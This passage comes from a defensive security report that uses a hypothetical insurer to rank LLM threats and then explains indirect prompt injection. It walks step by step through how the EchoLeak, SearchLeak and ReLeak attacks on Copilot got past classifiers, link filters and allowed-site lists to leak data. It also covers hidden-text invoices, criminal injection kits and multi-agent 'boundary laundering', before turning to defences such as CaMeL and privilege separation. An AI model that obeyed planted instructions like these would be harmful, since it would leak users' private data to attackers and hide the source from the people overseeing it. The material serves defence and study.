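Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] ≈ 3.595

Score = 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5 out of 10

Finally, the insurer checks how defences would change the score. If a filter makes the planted-instruction attack complex, AC falls to 0.44, which lowers the execution step to 1.6 and the total to 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give each defence a cost level from 1 to 4, which a team can compare with the reduction in the score.

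### Limits of the score

One of the method's rules can make a system look safer when it has become more exposed. The analyst must rate the execution step as complex if at least half of the preconditions are complex. Suppose the insurer finds a second way to plant text, through a difficult attack on a translation service. One way in is now simple and the other complex, so the score for the execution step falls to 1.6 and the total falls from 6.5 to 5.3, even though the attacker has gained an option and still has the first. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe counting a tie as complex as conservative, but in this case it makes the threat look less serious.

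Scoring a path by its lowest-scoring step also ignores the path's length. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance at each of five steps, the chance of completing them all is about 3%, yet the method would give the whole path the same score as one step. Logging and alarms do not change exploitability, even though they can greatly reduce the damage. Analysts may also disagree about which old software flaw a new LLM attack resembles.

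Other researchers had found that CVSS gives individual LLM attacks nearly the same scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that scores for whole attack paths differ more than scores for single attacks. Their most useful finding may be that conventional attacks, attacks on models and manipulated prompts often pass through the same few points. The insurer's mail connector is such a point, because an attacker can use it to send files out with either a stolen key or a planted instruction. The scores can help the insurer find those points and compare designs, but they are not probabilities and do not measure how much money is at risk.

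### Estimating the yearly loss

To estimate the money at risk, the insurer can multiply the chance of an attack in a year by the loss it would cause. The probabilities below are invented:

| Threat | Chance per year | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a connector's credentials | 5–20% | £2–5 million | £100,000–£1 million |
| Poisoning of a supplier's base model | 0.1–1% | £2–5 million | £2,000–£50,000 |

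The losses are roughly in line with IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), which gives an average of £3.13 million for a British breach and £5.46 million for one in financial services. There is no similar check on the probabilities, because IBM studied only breached organisations and Verizon does not say how many similar companies had no incident.

The two ranges do not overlap, so credential theft ranks first whichever values the insurer picks. If the losses are equal, the chance of poisoning would have to be above 5% a year, five times its upper estimate, to exceed even the lowest estimate for theft.

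The assumption of equal losses is easier to overturn. A backdoor in the supplier's model could make the assistant overpay claims for a long time before anyone noticed. If it raised ten payouts a day by £3,000 each, the loss over a year would be

10 × £3,000 × 365 = £10.95 million

At a 1% chance, the expected loss from poisoning is £109,500 a year, slightly more than the low estimate of £100,000 for credential theft. An insurer that accepted both figures would rank poisoning above credential theft.

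The insurer's own defences can also change the order. If it gave each connector a narrow, short-lived credential and this cut the chance of theft to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to £10,000–£25,000, which is within the range for poisoning. The insurer should therefore repeat the calculation after every major change to its defences.

### Why specialists rank the threats differently

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the ten most serious risks for LLM applications. Prompt injection is first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs), supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter. The data came from 7,714 incidents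 in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify.

Prompt injection would not be in the top ten based on incident data alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The vote can easily outweigh the incident data because it makes up 75% of the score. If each part were scored from 0 to 1, a risk with a perfect vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A risk with a perfect incident score would need at least 0.67 in the vote to match it.

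OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be true, but the same explanation could be given for almost any low count. A better reason to doubt the count is that the databases mainly list flaws in products, so an attack on one company's assistant may never appear in them. In the European insurance survey, most users of generative AI were still at the trial stage and agents were rare, which suggests that few companies had much for attackers to inject prompts into.

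The vote and the incident data also differed on misinformation, OWASP's term for wrong or misleading output that people or programs act on. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the data. It can happen without an attacker, so it isn't in the table of threats, but the insurer could still lose money if its assistant gives a confident but wrong reading of a policy.

FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes OWASP's separate list for agents, which begins with hijacking an agent's goal and also covers poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. The insurer needs both lists because its assistant can act on claims as well as answer questions.

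Conventional security teams usually put identity and suppliers first. Verizon's data support the emphasis on suppliers, but credentials ranked below both vulnerabilities and phishing as a way in. Phishing is often an attempt to steal credentials, though, and in finance and insurance, phishing and credentials together accounted for 35% of breaches, against 22% for vulnerabilities. Permissions also matter after the break-in. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that in 83% of incidents where attackers gained extra privileges, they did so without exploiting a vulnerability. Unpatched software still belongs near the top of the list, though a ranking built only around AI could easily miss it.

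Much machine-learning research focuses on poisoning and evasion, but in IBM's figures both were less common than cloud misconfigurations and cost less on average. This gives little support for ranking either first across a whole company. The insurer's fraud model is an exception, because anyone who files a false claim wants a low score, and the insurer would probably record a successful evasion as an ordinary fraud loss rather than a cyber incident.

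These rankings cover different systems, so they conflict less than they seem to. OWASP considers only LLM applications, Verizon covers entire companies, and much of the research on evasion concerns models like the insurer's fraud model, which scores claims. The insurer needs a separate ranking for each system. For the assistant, theft and misuse of connector credentials come first. Indirect prompt injection is a close second because anyone who can send an email can attempt it, and compromised suppliers are third. Poisoning of a supplier's base model ranks low unless the insurer finds that it could cause a much larger loss than a stolen credential. For the fraud model, evasion comes first, followed by poisoning through false claims and then extraction by brokers.

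## How instructions hidden in mail and documents take over an assistant

Indirect prompt injection, the second-ranked threat to the insurer's assistant, exploits the way an application combines its own instructions with outside text.

### Why planted text works

Suppose a garage sends the insurer a repair invoice with an extra paragraph in white letters on a white background. The paragraph contains an instruction for whoever handles the invoice to send the customer's file to an outside address. An adjuster who opens the invoice sees nothing unusual. The software that prepares it for the assistant extracts the text but ignores its colour, so the hidden paragraph enters the document store with the rest of the invoice.

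When the adjuster later asks about the repair, the application joins the developer's instructions (s), the adjuster's question (u) and the retrieved passages (d) into one sequence. The probability of the next token t depends on all of it:

P(t | s₁ … sₐ, u₁ … u_b, d₁ … d_c)

Every token in the sequence can affect the result, and the calculation doesn't restrict instructions to s and u. Developers train models to follow instructions, so text that reads like a request makes the model more likely to produce output that fulfils it. With made-up numbers, the chance that the model calls the mail tool might be 0.1% after an ordinary invoice and 30% after one with the planted paragraph. If it does, the surrounding software receives a normal tool request and carries it out with the connector's credentials.

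Most applications use special markers to show where the developer's text in a prompt ends and the user's begins, but these markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give more weight to text in some positions than in others, but a well-written passage can sometimes override that training.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Security teams have dealt with a similar-looking problem for almost thirty years. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the insurer's website asks customers for a claim number and pastes whatever they type into a query. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change the query and perhaps read every claim in the database. This is SQL injection, and developers prevent it with a parameterised query, which leaves a gap for the value:

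SELECT status FROM claims WHERE number = ?

The program sends the value separately, after the command is fixed, so the database only compares the value with its claim numbers. A fragment of SQL matches none of them, and the query returns nothing.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but in an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'", so a developer cannot separate the two. David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults.

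The argument convincingly explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will resist injection. A parameterised query works whatever the attacker types, but a model's resistance is behaviour learned from examples. The argument is less useful for predicting how often attacks succeed. LLMs in general read their prompts as a single stream of tokens, yet in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security vendor's benchmark, success rates against 22 models range from 2.4% to 91.4%. Models can evidently learn to resist most planted instructions without a boundary between instructions and data. This is consistent with the advice of David C, who recommends techniques that make injection harder and warns against products that claim to stop it.

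Companies that build models into their products have not promised a complete cure either. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), a post from Google's generative AI security team, describes injection as a problem that a company cannot simply "solve" before moving on, because models are becoming more autonomous and read such varied content.

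A future model could carry a label of origin on every token, so that an invoice could never pass for the developer's instructions. That would probably help, but the insurer wants its assistant to act on some outside requests. When a customer writes to correct the date of an accident, the assistant should follow that instruction or pass it on. The parameterised query works so well because a claim number never needs to be anything except data. The right response to a letter, however, depends on who sent it and what that person may change, and token labels cannot determine this. David C concludes that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

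### How EchoLeak got past four controls

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, outlined earlier, is the best-documented case. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs built the attack by overcoming one obstacle at a time.

To get its email into Copilot's prompt, the group repeated the instructions under headings on different office topics, such as leave and onboarding. Search software commonly splits a long text into chunks and indexes each separately, so one long email could match many different questions.

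Microsoft's first control was a classifier, a model that sorts content into harmless and suspicious. It was meant to keep planted instructions from reaching the LLM. Aim Labs addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia notes that such classifiers are hard to train because good examples of real injections are scarce.

The second control removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. This gave Aim Labs an attack that worked if the employee clicked the link.

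To avoid needing a click, the group used an image address instead, because browsers load images automatically. The third control, a content security policy, restricted the browser to loading material from a list of approved sites. The attacker's site was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were. A SharePoint service would fetch an outside address on request, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation, so the browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the attacker's site.

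Copilot also names the sources behind its answers, which could have led the employee to the strange email. But the email contained an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot did not cite it.

"Zero-click" means the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack worked only once they asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attacker could then take anything in the model's context, including earlier conversation and retrieved files. According to Ravia, a customer's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

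*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the dates from public material. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Public reports mention early work on a fix in April, and Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and neither company knew of any real attack.

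The failures in the link removal and the approved list were ordinary software faults that engineers can find and repair. The classifier and the source references failed because of the email's wording, which an attacker can always change.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak in 2026

Copilot had similar faults a year later. *SearchLeak*, which the security company Varonis published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack that needed a single click on a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to block it. Text in the address filled in Copilot's search box, and Copilot treated it as instructions. It searched the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.

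Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any such image into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. In the demonstration, the stolen data was the subject line of an email, where companies often put one-time login codes.

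Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* notes no reports of active exploitation. SearchLeak's instructions were in the link itself, so it differs slightly from the attack that the insurer faces from a hidden paragraph in an invoice. But data could leave in nearly the same way as in EchoLeak, because in both cases an approved Microsoft service would fetch any address it received. Varonis advises companies to look for such services on their approved lists and to clean a model's output before the browser displays any of it.

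On 3 December 2026 the group behind EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato, published three more attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click chains that turn emails into data theft. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. The attacks got past a documented block on outbound traffic from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

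Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in saying so, but its researchers did find three new attack routes through Copilot, which Microsoft had been repairing since early 2025.

### What criminals have done so far

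Security researchers built EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. There is less evidence that criminals use such attacks, but it is growing. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed criminal forums advertise tools for planting instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month.

The calendar tool may be the most worrying for a company with an office assistant. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient has accepted it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings will then read the planted text. One advertised invitation included a command for the assistant to delete the instructions afterwards. Proofpoint also tested a PDF from one of the tools on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. None of them flagged the file, which contained a planted sentence but no malicious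 software. Some of the tools may not work, and Proofpoint doubts that an assistant would read the part of the file where one seller had put the text.

When Proofpoint wrote, it had not seen criminals use hidden text in email regularly or on a large scale. It suspects they have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant. An attacker who already sends phishing emails can add a hidden paragraph with almost no extra effort, so the insurer should expect to receive some emails like these.

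Google looked for planted instructions on the public web, using an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month but no private email. It searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Many of those it found were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase may be from a small base.

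### Defences on the model's side

Developers have three main ways to make a model less likely to follow planted text: filtering it out, marking it as outside content, and training the model to ignore instructions in it.

A detection filter examines incoming content before the model reads it. The simplest filters block known phrases, but David C warns against this approach because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Classifiers are more flexible, but the EchoLeak email passed one because it was worded like a normal message to a colleague. Filters also raise false alarms. When Google searched only for common injection phrases, most matches were harmless, including many research papers and articles about prompt injection. An insurer's mail is full of requests to send, change or pay something, so a strict filter would hold back many honest customers' messages.

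Even a very good filter lets some attacks through. If each attempt has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter catches 99% of attacks, each attempt has a probability p of 0.01 of getting through, and an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison calls such a filter "effectively worthless" as security, because an attacker will keep looking for an attempt that works and needs only one. This is a little harsh, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts, as David C points out, so a filter that records what it blocks can give the insurer an early warning.

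Marking puts outside text between tags and tells the model to treat everything inside them as information only. David C reports that Microsoft's researchers found this makes injection harder, and adds that even simple tags can help. Reddy and Gujral write that strict separation of this kind could have blocked EchoLeak, but in their table of defences they rate tagging as unable to stop the final, click-free leak. They ran no experiments, so the table is a prediction, and they don't settle whether tagging would have stopped the attack. Like other markers in a prompt, tags work only as far as the model has learned to follow them.

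Developers can train the model on many examples in which a document contains an instruction and the correct response is to carry on with the user's task. This training adjusts the model's parameters to make that response more likely. It is the only one of the three defences that changes the model itself, and it needs no extra software when the assistant runs. Developers usually change several things between versions, so outsiders can rarely tell how much of an improvement came from this training.

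All three defences make an attack less likely to work, but a boundary would block the action whatever the text contained. Attackers have defeated most published defences of this kind by adapting to them. David C therefore puts more trust in ordinary software that limits what the assistant can do after it has read something hostile.

### How often attacks succeed against current models

PromptArmor's benchmark, published in late 2026, compares 22 models from different developers. It takes office tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, and plants attacks in them. Software generates these attacks from real attack chains that PromptArmor's researchers have discovered. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. The table shows the attack success rate,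 the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, for ten of the models.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
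| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The percentages are all consistent with 210 attempts per model. If each model was tested that many times, Gemini 4 Carbon failed five times and Grok 4.5 failed 192 times. The margins of error for the two Gemini 4 models overlap, so their order may be due to chance.

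Newer models usually did better. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, so the insurer cannot assume that an upgrade will make its assistant safer.

PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from reporting high attack success rates. It also reports that it knows of no other benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. A model can therefore resist every attack in one set and fail against a newer set.

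None of the 720 attempts succeeded in the Claude Code test that Anthropic commissioned, whereas attacks on Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 10% of the time in PromptArmor's test. Both results can be correct, because the first test covered a coding agent and the second covered office work, and they used different attacks. Anthropic also has an interest in showing a low success rate, while PromptArmor has an interest in showing a high one. The insurer's assistant reads mail and invoices, so PromptArmor's tasks are the closer match.

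The two figures don't measure the insurer's own risk. PromptArmor prepared its test cases in advance, but someone attacking the insurer could study a failed email, rewrite it and try again, which would raise the rate of successful attacks. Limits on the assistant's permissions and outgoing messages would lower that rate, because they can stop an attack even after the model has followed the hidden instructions.

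The formula for filters gives a rough estimate of how much a better model helps. If every attempt were independent and the insurer's assistant failed as often as the models in the table, an attacker would have at least an even chance of success after two emails against GPT-5.6 Sol, nine against GPT-6 Astra and 29 against Gemini 4 Carbon. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores an email once will probably ignore an identical copy. But sending 29 different emails is still little work, so the insurer should choose a resistant model and also plan for an attack that succeeds.

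## Limiting what a connected model can read and do

Ordinary software can limit what the assistant reads and does, even when the model fails to reject a planted instruction. A request reaches these controls in a fixed order, starting with the document search.

### Checking access before the search

Checking a user's permissions before searching the document store keeps files the user isn't allowed to open out of the prompt. If the system checks only after the model has written its answer, a filter has to detect restricted content even when the model has paraphrased it. For example, a trainee adjuster might ask the assistant why a claim took so long to settle, when the best match is a medical report the trainee isn't allowed to open. The answer "The claimant was recovering from an operation" may share no phrase with the report and still disclose what is in it.

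The software could also search the whole store first and remove forbidden passages before it builds the prompt. This keeps the report out too, but it can leave the model with little to work from. If the trainee may read a fifth of the store and the search returns the ten closest passages, about two will remain, whereas a search of only the permitted fifth would return ten passages the trainee may read.

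In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that the right place for a protection depends on where the data would leak. For example, removing customers' names from the data store protects every later step, but an adjuster can then no longer find a file by name. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat access control as a separate layer of defence because neither injection filters nor model training alone can prevent the extraction of private documents.

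An insurer's AI assistant has to pass the claims adjuster's identity to the document store so that the store can check that adjuster's access rights. If the assistant uses its own service account, the store checks the assistant's rights instead, and a trainee can get any document the assistant can open. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving the agent no more access than the user has, and less where possible. For example, an adjuster may have access to 50,000 claims, but the assistant needs only one of them to answer a question about a single repair.

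### Identities and credentials

The insurer's assistant still shares an account with the nightly claims import. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The import can then keep its permission to write thousands of records, while the assistant gets permission to amend one claim at a time. The log will also show which one changed a payout.

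The agencies advise replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. If a thief copies a key at a random time while it is valid, the key has half its lifetime left on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute key. Short lifetimes help less against an attacker who stays inside the system and can copy each new key.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that store credentials on disk in plain text. A later, harmless request to read "the recent log" can bring a credential into the prompt. Plug-ins for these agents inherit all of the agent's privileges, so a plug-in that needs one configuration file can read every file the agent can. The insurer can keep credentials out of the prompt by storing them in the connector, which adds them to a request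 after the model has finished writing it.

### Checking every action

A permission that is appropriate when granted can become unsafe within hours. The agencies describe a hypothetical support agent whose owner gave a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker compromised the component and could use account-management functions because the agent still relied on the old authorisation. The company had also not separated its agents properly, so the attacker then reached the ones that handled billing and refunds.

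The agencies recommend a central policy service that checks each request as it happens. For the insurer, the service would check whether this adjuster may change this claim by this amount now. If the adjuster moved to another team at noon, the service would reject an amendment at 12:05.

The assistant should also have a list of permitted tools, and each tool should do as little as possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the standard "find" command can run code on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a tool that only searches. The insurer can likewise replace a mail tool that accepts any address with one that accepts a claim number and looks up the customer's address. Lists of permitted websites need the same care, because EchoLeak sent data out through an approved service that forwarded requests.

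If the assistant writes and runs code, for example to add up repair costs, that code should run in a sandbox with only the connections it needs. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox does not prevent misuse of the code's results. In a database agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss, private data could still leak through the analysis and charts the agent is supposed to produce.

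### Matching privileges to the author of the content

These controls are based on the adjuster's rights, but a planted instruction comes from someone else. According to a rule David C quotes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. A stranger who emails the insurer cannot amend claims, so the assistant should not be able to do so while it is reading the stranger's email.

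When a prompt contains text by several people, the assistant should keep only the rights that all of them share:

allowed actions = R(adjuster) ∩ R(author 1) ∩ … ∩ R(author n)

Here R is the set of actions a person may take in the insurer's systems. The adjuster may read and amend claims, write to customers and check payments. A garage may submit invoices and check payments on them. Once the assistant has read the garage's invoice, it can only check payments on that garage's invoices, because that is the only action both the adjuster and the garage may take.

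The order in which the assistant reads documents also matters. If it opened a medical report before the invoice, lowering its privileges afterwards does not remove the report from the prompt. The software must also delete the report from the prompt or block every outbound channel.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that uses two agents with different access tokens. One agent handles trusted data and has a token with the user's full privileges. The other handles untrusted content, has a token for a minimal set of tools, and sees only the data that the system explicitly passes to it.

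The rule would make the insurer's assistant much less useful if it were applied strictly. A customer's letter about a repair bill should often lead to an amendment, but the model that reads the letter is not allowed to make one. Some other component has to make the change without following any instructions in the letter.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, limits what a connected model can read and do by using two models and an ordinary program. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans and uses tools while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design clearly.

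Suppose an adjuster asks the assistant to tell the customer on claim 4417 what the repair cost. The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program, which might have three steps:

1. Fetch the invoice for claim 4417 and store it as "invoice".
2. Ask the quarantined model for the repair total in "invoice" and store the answer as "total".
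3. Send "total" to the customer on claim 4417.

A conventional software interpreter runs the program. The privileged model can refer to "total" but never receives its value. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer's file to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything and can at worst return a false total.

A false value can still cause harm, so CaMeL also tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code inspects the tool, the values and their tags, and either allows or refuses the call. The insurer's policy for mail could be

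send(x, r) is allowed only if r ∈ Readers(x)

and when the program combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result:

Readers(x + y) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y)

The insurer, the garage and the customer may read the repair total, but only the insurer and the customer may read a doctor's note. If a message contains both, the interpreter will send it to the customer but not to the garage.

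### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine a plan, and the system can make only the tool calls in that plan. The plan can include branches, such as "if the total exceeds €5,000, ask a manager". Untrusted data may affect which branch runs, but it cannot add a branch.

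The guarantee holds only if everything in the request comes from the user. If an adjuster pastes a paragraph from a suspicious email into the request, the privileged model will treat it as trusted text. The protection for data also depends on correct tags and policies. If the insurer marks the supplier portal as a permitted reader of every document, CaMeL will let medical reports through.

CaMeL has performed very well in security tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of this kind would probably be below about 3/629, or 0.5%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that software rewrote after each failure. One filter stopped every fixed attack but let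 through 28% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

The same studies found that CaMeL left many tasks unfinished. In the SecureClaw comparison, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because the model has to write a whole program.

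CaMeL reduces task completion less when the underlying model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to complete together. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any results. An insurer with dozens of poorly documented internal tools would have to do the same.

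Some tasks don't suit a plan written in advance. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives software engineering as an example, because a programmer runs the code, looks at the error and changes approach. Much of an adjuster's work is more predictable, though investigating a suspicious claim is not.

### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent stored the resulting summary without reading it, as CaMeL requires, but then pasted it into a request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to its plan that emailed the applicants'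 details to an outside address.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent a message containing trusted instructions and a separate set of variables that the agent's planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The table shows attack success rates on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model in each setting.

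| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the individually protected agents used boundary laundering. The researchers set no data policies in these tests, so the results measure the protection gained by separating the plan from the data, without the tags. GPT-5.5 resisted all the fixed attacks even without CaMeL, so those attacks reveal little about how much CaMeL helps it.

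CaMeL checks its policies while the plan is running, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues instead translate the plan into a model of its possible states and check the order of steps before anything runs. For example, an insurer could require an approval before any large payout. If a plan lacks one, the privileged model receives an example of how the plan would break the rule and tries again. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

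### Design patterns for narrower tasks

A company may not need anything as general as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably secure with current language models, and propose six patterns for agents with narrower tasks. All six require that untrusted input an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | Possible use at the insurer | What can still go wrong |
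|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Directing customers to the right web page | It cannot help with requests outside the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Emailing today's appointments to a manager | Planted text can change what the email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines | Finding this month's invoices | A false document can pass as an invoice |
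| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles the quarantined model's output without seeing it | Drafting a reply to a garage | The draft itself can contain an attacker's text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Requests with several steps | False values, unless policies stop them |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Quoting a premium to a customer | The prompt can still affect the search |

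Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, including an email assistant, but these are design exercises, not deployed systems. They advise combining patterns because one alone can leave gaps. In the email assistant, for example, a fixed plan stops a hostile message from adding an action but not from changing the text of a reply that the user asked for.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the privileged model, but no free text. No injection succeeded against their prototypes for shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing software. *L3M* (2026) quantifies this kind of restriction. If a quarantined reader can return only one of three fixed words, each answer gives the untrusted page at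 most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the agent that acts, as long as timing and failures reveal nothing more.

The way staff phrase their requests also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues compared tasks by how much the user left to outside content. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, as in "do everything on this list". The rate was 63.9% or lower for tasks where the user named the action. Adjusters should therefore ask the assistant to record the repair total from a letter, not to follow whatever instructions the letter contains.

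### Human approval

A person should approve any action that could do serious damage. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends judging actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, and lists deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out of the network as actions that call for approval. Designers or operators should decide when approval is required. If that decision were left to the model, a planted instruction could make it skip approval.

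People are poor at checking long runs of mostly harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless. A test in which only 13.6% of people refused a dangerous command is stronger evidence. According to the blog Hyrax, the refusal rate in that test fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its software reviews actions better than people do, but the decline fits what researchers already knew about fatigue.

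A second approver helps less than one might expect. If two adjusters each caught 17% of harmful requests independently, the share that got past both would be

0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 69%

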